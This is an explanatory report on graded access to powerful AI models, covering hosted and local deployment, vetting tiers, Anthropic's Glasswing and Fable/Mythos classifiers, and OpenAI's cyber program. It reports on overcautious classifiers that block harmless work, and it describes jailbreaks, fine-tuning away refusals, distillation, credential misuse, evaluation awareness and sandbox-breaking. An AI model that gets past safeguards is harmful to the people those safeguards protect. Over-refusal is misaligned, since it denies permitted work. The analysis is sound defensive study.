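# Tiered and supervised access to powerful AI models, from hosted services to local copies

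## What it means to grade access to an AI model

Graded access means letting people use an AI model to different degrees, depending on who they are, where the model runs and who monitors their use. A company might offer a restricted version to the public, a fuller one to security firms whose identity it has checked, and the underlying files to nobody. Companies do this because some models can help with serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems, and because people trying to prevent that harm often ask for the same help as people trying to cause it.

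A large AI model consists mainly of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with powerful enough computers and a usable copy of the files that store the weights can run the model. Running it, which means feeding in a prompt and computing an answer, is called inference and doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning, which does change them, is further training of a finished model, usually on a far smaller set of examples. It can add an ability or remove a habit, including the habit of refusing some requests.

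Developers train their models to refuse certain requests. They also monitor use, ban accounts, and run classifiers, which are separate automated systems that check prompts and answers for forbidden content. Together these measures are the model's safeguards. Refusals are trained into the weights and remain when the weights are moved, but monitoring and account bans are lost because they depend on the machines and staff around the model. This largely determines what a company can still do about misuse once its model runs somewhere else.

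An ability is dual-use if it serves both harmful and beneficial ends. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Misuse in this sense depends on the user's purpose, which the text of a request may not reveal. Shah and colleagues report that no one had yet found a technique for removing a dangerous ability altogether, which would solve this problem, and that removal might damage too many good uses. They recommend combining several measures: training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, securing the weights against theft, and restricting dangerous abilities to vetted users and purposes.

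With vetting, a provider gives different users different levels of access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, distinguishes three communities that seek access to the strongest models: governments that want to assess a model before anyone else has it, independent evaluators who test its safety and security, and defenders who use it to protect computer systems. A provider can sort them with a know-your-customer check, which is modelled on banking rules and verifies a user's identity and purpose.

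Where a model runs matters as much as who uses it. In hosted access, the user sends requests over a network to a model on machines that belong to the provider (the company that developed the model and sets its terms) or to an operator (a cloud company that runs the model). Anthropic sells access to its Claude models both ways. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs the inference when customers use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, while Anthropic runs it on the Claude Platform on AWS. An on-premises deployment puts the model in the customer's own building, with or without a link to the provider or operator. A deployment with no such link is called disconnected, or air-gapped. In local use, the user runs the model on hardware they control and has full access to the weights.

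The remaining dimension is supervision, meaning who can see the requests and who can act on what they see. The setting limits how much supervision is possible but does not determine how much takes place. A hosted customer may have a contract for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after processing them. That customer gets less scrutiny than one who uses the same machines under ordinary terms. An access tier is a particular combination of these dimensions, with its own entry conditions, permitted abilities and supervision.

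### Shevlane's argument for structured access

The idea comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), a University of Oxford book chapter that named and justified what OpenAI had already begun to do with its language model GPT-3. Debate at the time centred on publication norms, meaning which papers, code and models a laboratory should release. Shevlane thought this too narrow. A file of weights is information that people can inspect and copy, but it is also a tool when run on the right computer, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. He compares the arrangement to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

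He argues that partial disclosure works poorly for dual-use software because no amount of information lets the recipient do only good things with it. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code for producing text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online had the whole system. Disclosure is also irreversible, and anyone who receives a file can pass it on.

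Structured access therefore needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. They include trained refusals, output filters, and procedures such as vetting. Modification and reproduction controls prevent the user from altering the system, or building another one, to escape the use controls. Neither kind is very effective alone. Someone can retrain a downloadable model to remove its refusals, and vetting achieves little if an approved user can give the file to an unapproved one.

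In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane prefers cloud services to distributing software because developers need to stop users from undoing the restrictions. He considers protecting local copies with licence keys that expire, models that work well only with a secret key, extra weights that ruin performance if anyone alters them, and hardware that is difficult to open. He notes that driverless cars need this kind of protection because they cannot count on a constant connection. But he calls the effort "an uphill struggle", since the developer cannot directly monitor what happens on a user's computer and a motivated attacker may recover the model anyway. A cloud user has no copy to modify, and the developer can enforce rules on how the model is used. OpenAI sorted proposed uses of GPT-3 into generally safe, forbidden and case-by-case, and it could watch for violations and block the accounts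 responsible. Shevlane connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they become apparent, since a developer that still holds the model can narrow its scope or withdraw it.

This argument rests on early examples. They show that a host can monitor use, but not how often monitoring would catch a careful misuser. Shevlane also acknowledges that cloud hosting requires infrastructure that many academic laboratories lack, and he suggests a shared hub to host models for them.

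Shevlane spends the most time on the objection that structured access centralizes power in companies with a commercial interest in selling the service. He replies that governments or civil society bodies could set the rules. He also doubts that giving a technology away distributes power, because someone who downloads a model can use it freely but has no say over how others use it, and because some tools mostly help those who are already strong. If modern handcuffs became widely available, for example, the police would still be the ones making arrests. The handcuffs comparison fits workplace surveillance software, another of his examples, better than it fits a tool for finding software flaws, which a small firm without security staff may need more than a large one does. Having outside bodies set the rules was also only a proposal, and Shevlane notes that OpenAI decided which applications of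 GPT-3 to permit.

### What the host of a model can do

A hosted request passes several points at which the provider can intervene. Training may have taught the model to refuse it. A classifier can block the prompt, or block the answer before the user sees it. The provider can also log both and compare requests over time, which can reveal a forbidden task that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces and spread over weeks or several accounts. If a pattern emerges, the provider can suspend the account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* cites the safety value of "monitoring across time and accounts" as a reason the company wanted to retain business customers' data.

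The provider can also patch the model, tighten a filter or withdraw an ability that turned out to be dangerous, and the change applies to everyone who uses that service. Because the weights stay on the provider's machines, users cannot copy them directly or fine-tune them freely, though Shevlane points out that a provider can offer fine-tuning through its service and vet each proposed change. A user can still copy the model indirectly by collecting a great many of its answers and training a new model on them, a technique called distillation. Limits on the number of requests make this harder but not impossible.

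How many of these powers survive depends on the setting:

| Provider's power | Hosted access | Connected on-premises | Disconnected | Local use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse through training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until the user trains it out |
| Filter prompts and answers | Yes | Yes, on machines in the customer's building | Only with filters installed beforehand | No; the user can leave filters off |
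| Log requests | Yes, unless the contract rules it out | Records stay with the customer | Records stay with the customer | No |
| Compare requests over time | Yes, where logs exist | Only if the customer shares records | Only if the customer shares records | No |
| Suspend an account | Yes | Probably, through the link or through the customer | Only through the customer | No |
| Patch or withdraw the model | Yes | Yes, through the operator's link | Only when someone brings in an update | No; old copies keep working |
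| Prevent copying of weights | Yes, barring theft | Depends on the hardware and the operator | Depends on the hardware and the customer | No |
| Prevent unapproved fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, while the weights stay sealed | Yes, while the weights stay sealed | No |

A recent example for the connected on-premises column is AWS's December 2026 announcement that customers could run Claude in their own data centers. Gigazine's *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始* (2026) reports that inference, automatic safety checks and retained data remain in the customer's data center, while management and software updates go through an outside AWS region. Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) adds that the model's provider cannot see the customer's content. Filtering and patching therefore continue, but the provider can no longer see the requests. Whether the weights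 stay sealed depends on confidential computing, meaning hardware that shields what it processes even from people with physical access to it. The disconnected column is less certain because most of its entries are inferred from the lack of a connection, and contracts and hardware vary.

### One request in four settings

Suppose a user asks for a working exploit, a program that uses a known software flaw to break into a machine. The software's maker has published a fix, but many organizations haven't installed it yet. A defender who wants to find out which of their own machines are still vulnerable and an attacker who wants to break into other people's can make this request in the same words.

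With hosted access, the response to a request depends first on the account's tier. If the user is an anonymous member of the public, the classifier may block the request or the model may refuse it. If the user is a vetted security firm, the provider may have relaxed both safeguards, in which case the firm gets the exploit. The provider can still keep a record of the account's requests. If the account later asks for help against a dozen organizations unrelated to the firm's declared work, the record gives the provider grounds to ask questions or suspend the account, but the provider can't take back the first exploit.

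If the model runs in the firm's own building but stays connected to the provider, the same classifier can check the same requests, and the provider can still send a better classifier later. But the logs stay with the firm, so the provider learns of the later requests against strangers only if someone at the firm reads the logs and reports them, or if an automatic check sends an alarm.

Without a connection to the provider, a local copy of the model gets new filters only when someone physically brings them in. If users elsewhere discover a prompt that gets past the model's refusals (a jailbreak), the provider can fix its hosted service, but the disconnected copy stays vulnerable. The provider may also never learn that someone asked the disconnected copy for an exploit.

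A model running on the user's own hardware may refuse a request at first, but the user can fine-tune the refusal away or download a copy that someone else has already altered. They can then repeat the request as often as their hardware can process it, and there is no account to suspend. If the model can write an exploit, the remaining defence is for organizations to patch the vulnerability it targets before anyone uses it against them.

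### Two meanings of on-site

"On-site" can refer to the developer's site or the customer's, and the level of supervision differs between the two. The developer closely watches outside testers who work on its premises, but customers who run a model on their own premises have bought, among other things, some privacy from the developer.

Testers need supervision because they ask for more access than customers get. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, extended Shevlane's idea to outside researchers and proposed giving them the minimum access their work requires. How much that is has since been disputed. Apollo Research (2026), an organization that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that a model's awareness of being evaluated can undermine tests that rely only on its answers and written reasoning, so evaluators need to look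 inside the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) also recommends controlled but substantial access to a model's internals, and notes that AI still lacks recognized international guidelines like those of the nuclear energy industry.

The fullest account of the risks of such access is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), also from the Royal United Services Institute. It uses three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and sees answers, with only basic documentation. Grey-box access adds partial views of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each word fragment, and may include fine-tuning. White-box access gives the tester full access to the weights, internal computations and training data.

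The Access–Risk Matrix by Hurel and colleagues rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of harm. A high rating means that the access is a primary mechanism for the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. They rate sending prompts high for getting around safeguards and medium for model theft, which can be done through distillation. They rate permission to read the internals high for theft, since a tester could steal the weights. Permission to change the internals is rated high for tampering, getting around safeguards, harmful use of the model and access that continues after its authorization ends. They find some risk in every type of access and judge this one the riskiest overall.

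The ratings are expert judgments based on three workshops and consultations with 39 specialists, published research and reported incidents, and the paper describes them as indicative. Google supported the project. The paper covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. The controls it lists are security screening of staff, logging and review of sessions, environments that prevent testers from exporting anything, time-limited access, and credentials that expire automatically. Most of these would work for remote testers. Testing on the developer's premises can add a physical barrier, because no copy of the weights has to leave the site.

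A customer can have a model in its own data center and still have only limited access to it. In the AWS service, the customer provides the space and electricity, and AWS installs and runs the machines, so the weights are on the customer's premises. The customer can use the model's ordinary functions but may not inspect or alter its internals, and the provider sees less than it would if it hosted the model. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, stresses that customers of the service remain dependent on AWS and Anthropic. That dependence is a drawback for buyers who want independence, but it gives a provider worried about misuse one of its few remaining forms of leverage.

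### Three kinds of misuser

The danger of supervising customers more lightly depends on who misuses the model. A dishonest customer gets access in its own name and either intends harm from the start or decides on it later. Identity checks are the obvious defence, and they work best against people who are bad at hiding incriminating facts. If the checks fail, the host still has its logs. Hurel and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025, in which a criminal used Claude's code tools to automate reconnaissance, credential theft and network penetration, potentially affecting at least 17 organizations. Anthropic could study this conduct because it took place on a service the company could monitor. If the same criminal had controlled an on-premises deployment, only the criminal's own people would have been able to read the records.

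Vetting is less effective against an insider at an honest customer. The bank or laboratory passes every check, and then one employee uses its access for private ends. A provider that hosts the model may see only slightly odd activity on a trusted customer's account, and it will often know less than the employer about what that employee's job requires. The customer can supervise its employees better, provided that it gives each one a separate login and reads its own logs. On-premises deployment therefore need not make an insider's work easier if the customer takes over monitoring. But the provider's safety then depends on how well hundreds of customers monitor their employees, which the provider has little means of checking.

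Someone who steals an account gets the access its owner had earned, without being vetted. Hurel and colleagues report that in August 2025, attackers stole the digital tokens that a chatbot called Drift used to connect to its customers' Salesforce databases, and used them to take large volumes of customer data. The tokens worked like passwords, so the databases accepted the attackers' requests as legitimate. Hardware security keys make this kind of theft harder, and a host that compares requests over time may notice that an account is being used differently and can then cut it off.

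A provider cannot stop someone who has stolen a model's weights by closing an account. Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, turned up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Anyone who obtains a usable copy of a model, wherever it leaked from, has it for local use, and the provider's powers over the original do not extend to that copy.

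## Anthropic's Mythos models: access for selected organizations

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its skill at breaking into software to its general ability to write and reason about code. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had spent a few weeks using the model to look for zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's own developers don't know about, and had found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times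 without catching the problem. The maintainers of both programs have since fixed these flaws.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give organizations access to the model for defence, instead of releasing it publicly. It named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations also got access. Accounts of the project often cite the figure of 40, which excludes the eleven named partners.

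Anthropic's main criterion was whether an organization built or maintained critical software. When the maintainers of an operating system or a browser fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, so a few dozen organizations could protect a large share of the world's computers. The selected organizations could use the model to scan their own code and open-source code, and for penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission.

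Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which it expected to cover much of the early work. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Partners had hosted access to the model, through Anthropic's own service or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They were to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

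Anthropic predicted that similar abilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and it wanted defenders to use the time before then to find and remove flaws. This can work only if the flaws such a model can find are few enough that removing them leaves attackers with noticeably less to exploit, and if defenders finish removing them before attackers get a comparable tool.

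A chosen list also disadvantages organizations that aren't on it. A hospital or a small software firm benefits from fixes to shared programs but gets no help with its own code. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and OpenAI has criticized the central selection of defenders. On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations to what it now described as roughly 50 initial partners. Each new organization had to meet its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

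### How long the lead lasted

The best outside evidence on the size of the head start comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* stresses that the simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring. The result therefore applies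 to poorly protected networks and does not show how the model would do against a company whose staff monitor its network.

The institute published new results on May 13. Kumail Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already released, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

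A rival's released model had matched Mythos Preview's April score within about five weeks of the announcement. The partners' head start was somewhat longer, because many of them had been using the model for several weeks before April 7. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would score as far apart as 3 and 6 by chance more than a third of the time, so two scores of 3 are weak evidence of equal skill. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that Anthropic was still ahead in May.

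For defenders, however, who is ahead matters less than when attackers can reach the level at which the partners started. The release of GPT-5.5 did not by itself mean that they could, since OpenAI was also vetting security researchers before giving them its more capable models, and a criminal with an ordinary account may not have got the help that the institute's testers got. But attackers were probably not going to be far behind. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, although the institute could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

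### The unauthorized access to Mythos Preview

On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person familiar with the matter. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, and that the group reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor.

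Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Bloomberg's source, who is close to the group, said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes. The published reports do not include logs that would confirm this.

If the account is right, the weak point was a supplier with legitimate access, and checks on the partner organizations would not have caught it. Two weeks passed between the first use and the press report, a long time for a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, though the company may have known about the access before it said so. Hosting limited the damage. The group could send requests to the model, but nothing in the reports suggests that it obtained the weights, so Anthropic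 could end the access by cancelling credentials.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

The security news site CyberScoop, reporting on the June expansion, wrote that Anthropic would not release Mythos-class models to the general public because the company lacked strong enough safeguards. A week later, on June 9, Anthropic announced that it now had those safeguards and released a new model in two forms. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned to offer selected biology researchers a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted instead.

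Both forms are the same underlying model, and most of the difference between them comes from the classifiers around it. Using classifiers costs less than training a weaker model for the public, and it lets Anthropic adjust the restrictions without retraining. The arrangement works only if the model is hosted, because anyone who ran the weights without the classifiers would in effect have Mythos.

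Classifiers check each Fable 5 request for cybersecurity content, biology and chemistry content, and attempts at distillation. If they flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user is notified of the switch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. A user whose harmless question is flagged still gets an answer, though a weaker one than Fable 5 would give.

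Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes the many users who never ask about security or biology, so it is a poor guide to how often it happens to those who do. The restriction is severe for those users. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", and at launch Fable 5 also passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. The company has since updated the biology safeguards to reduce false positives.

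The classifiers block a lot of harmless work by design. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a safety margin around the requests Anthropic most wants to block. The classifiers block plainly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities. They also block an outer band of requests that are probably innocent, so a jailbreak that moves the boundary slightly will usually unlock only requests in that band. Anthropic made this band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

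The early tests of the safeguards were encouraging, though most of what is known about them comes from Anthropic. Outside testers, to whom Anthropic offered rewards, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. AISI made progress towards one in only a brief testing period. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time. This is one reason it requires 30-day retention of data from these models.

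### The suspension of Fable 5

Three days after the launch, on the evening of Friday, June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was an export control, a rule that restricts which foreigners may receive a technology. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

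The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which is a Glasswing partner and also sells access to Claude. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. InfoQ (2026) cites reporting that Amazon's security team had flagged the jailbreak to the White House. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release as soon as possible.

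Anthropic complied but disputed the grounds. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the finding as a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor, already known flaws. The company argued that recalling models on that basis would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It later tested other models on the same material and reported that several weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave users only what they could already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. The government's reasoning is harder to assess because, by Anthropic's account, the letter gave no details of the security concern.

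The government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, after about 18 days. Fable 5 came back on July 1. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also raises more false alarms for programmers doing routine coding and debugging, even though the gap it closes had exposed nothing new, according to Anthropic's own evidence.

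Nobody had an agreed method for judging how serious the Amazon finding was, but Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic's evidence suggests the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion.

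Because Anthropic hosted Fable 5, it could withdraw the model from hundreds of millions of people in an evening. But the order also covered Mythos 5, so the partners lost their strongest tool too, and many were still waiting when the first US organizations got it back. In this case a government set the rules, as Shevlane had suggested, and Anthropic objected to how it did so. The company accepts that the state should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with published and technically grounded reasons. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality.

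### From a partner list to three tiers

On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then given vetted security teams looser safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Organizations now apply for one of three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the conditions and a test Anthropic ran, in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each of ten multistage cyber operations five times under the safeguards for each level of access.

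| Access | Who qualifies | Security work allowed | Result in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | Anyone | Code review, fixing known problems, finding flaws in one's own source code | All blocked at the first prompt |
| Defense Access | Security teams, small security firms, open-source maintainers, individual researchers with a record | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | 46 blocked at some point, 4 successful |
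| Red Team Access | Organizations only, such as security testing firms and government teams | The above, plus authorized penetration testing and simulated attacks | None blocked, 34 successful |
| Specialized Access | A small group that Anthropic reviews together with the US government | The above, plus tests of power grids, flight systems and similar targets | See below |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives a success rate of 67.6% for Specialized Access, which is the model's rate with no safeguards. The rate under Red Team Access is practically the same, at 34 out of 50 (68%), so on this test a Red Team member can use almost all of the model's capability. Automatic blocks still cover a few actions, such as deploying ransomware, but otherwise members are restricted only by a rule against attacking systems they don't have permission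 to test. Requests rarely reveal whether a system's owner has agreed, so Anthropic depends on choosing members well and noticing violations afterwards.

The entry conditions reflect this. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that Defense Access requires proof of identity, while Red Team Access also requires verification of the company, controlled credentials and a login method that resists phishing. The stricter login rules address account theft, and the controls on credentials may make it harder for an employee to share access with friends, as the contractor reportedly did in April. Neither measure would stop a dishonest employee from misusing an account at work. The four successes under Defense Access are also of some concern because individuals can join that tier and, although the success rate is low, a patient user can try more than five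 times.

On November 9, Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the versions current when the tiers opened, with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The new versions are again one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of what Mythos Preview cost. Fable 5.2 still passes blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 but now sends blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5.

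In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic also says that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If both claims are true and users made similar requests to both models, more than half of the earlier blocks stopped harmless work. The blocks would then have disrupted legitimate users in the first months considerably more than a figure of 5% of sessions suggests.

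Customers on the Claude Enterprise plan can now also use Mythos 5.2 without joining any tier. They use it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities, monitors the code as it changes and tracks whether the vulnerabilities have been fixed. Anthropic limits what these customers can do with the model instead of vetting them for full access. Claude Security is much less flexible than direct access, but it could reach many of the firms that the original list left out.

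### What the partners found and fixed

Nearly all the figures on Glasswing's results come from Anthropic, which compiled them from its own scans and partners' reports. By early June, the company had reported more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In October, it reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities that partners had found in their systems between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of the total were rated high or critical.

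The partner figures come from 33 organizations, which reported about 3,900 vulnerabilities each on average. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher than the total. That estimate calls for caution because the organizations that reported may have used the model most, in which case the rest would add less than their number suggests. ETV Bharat also notes that the reporting organizations sorted their findings in different ways. It is also unclear how many of the flaws attackers would ever have found.

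Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, described using successive Claude models on the Firefox browser throughout the year and finding "fewer, subtler bugs" each time. This fits the hope that defenders can exhaust the supply of flaws. But Grinstead also said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the number of discoveries made with Mythos 5.1, so only the flaws that the older model could find had been running out. Each stronger model seems to find flaws that earlier ones missed, so defenders need a new head start each time one appears.

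Patching has been much slower than discovery. Punto Informatico reports that more than 9,300 patches had been released by October, about one for every 14 vulnerabilities in Anthropic's count. The backlog could be smaller than this implies, because a single patch can fix several flaws and partners may not have reported all their repairs. Still, CyberScoop described patching as the bottleneck in June, and cited a joint report in which three security organizations warned that attackers using AI may find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

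Some of the help with repairs has not required Mythos. CyberScoop reports that organizations using Claude Security, which then ran on the publicly available Opus 4.8, had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. In August Anthropic added a fund of $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers, partly to support patching (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Money and staff for repairs may now matter more than another few weeks of exclusive access, because a rival's model matched the April test score in about five weeks and the partners were still working through their findings six months later.

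## OpenAI's cyber program: access by verified identity

OpenAI began loosening its safeguards for vetted security workers in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Anthropic chose organizations whose software many others depend on, while OpenAI lets anyone who does defensive security work apply to its program, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI tries to decide whom to admit mainly by verifying applicants' identities. In April it set out to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

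### From a pilot to the Blue and Red tiers

The pilot began with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that could work alone for hours or days. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions meant to stop attackers had long obstructed good-faith security work. Under the pilot, people who proved their identity would meet fewer refusals. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, says the check uses a photo of a government-issued identity document, which a company called Persona processes. Researchers who needed a still more permissive model had to ask for an invitation. Everyone in the program was still forbidden to steal data, make or spread malware, or test systems without permission.

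In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model fine-tuned to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs (software in the form that machines run) without the source code. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) reports that individuals could verify their identity online, while companies applied through an account representative. The model went first to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. OpenAI also warned that permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention, particularly for customers who reach them through another company's platform. A provider that stores nothing cannot compare a user's requests over time, and one that sells through an intermediary may not know who the user is.

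OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, and its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differed. One request was for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The default GPT-5.5 either blocked the chat or declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but would not run the exploit against a live internet address. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to do that and used it to break into a test service. The request did not establish who owned the address, but OpenAI had trained the model to comply and was relying on having admitted only people who would have permission.

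Users still ran into refusals, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had complained of high refusal rates from all the leading developers. OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), and in August it sorted access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives defenders GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's strongest general model, without the classifiers that normally screen security requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to find unknown flaws and build exploits.

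OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures how often each model completes advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue members. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Blue barely raises the rate because it removes the classifiers but not Sol's trained refusals. Its members gain more on work that this test leaves out, such as analysing malware or investigating a break-in.

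Red members mostly get a model that refuses fewer requests, and it is only sometimes more skilled. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on one benchmark and at judging the severity of new flaws. It did worse at finding flaws and reporting them clearly, and on a harder exploit benchmark run at its standard length. Still, OpenAI credits it with finding more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system that could let an intruder gain greater control of a machine. In one OpenAI demonstration, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied when a user asked for a tool to get past a Mac's password store and decrypt the browser's cookies, small files that can keep someone logged in. A penetration tester may need this tool, but a thief could use it to take over accounts. In May, OpenAI had listed credential theft among the activities that Trusted Access still blocked.

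Anthropic separates most of its access levels with classifiers around a single model. OpenAI trained a separate model for Red. Because the permissiveness is in that model's weights, anyone who stole them would have few refusals to remove.

| Access | Entry check | What the model will do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
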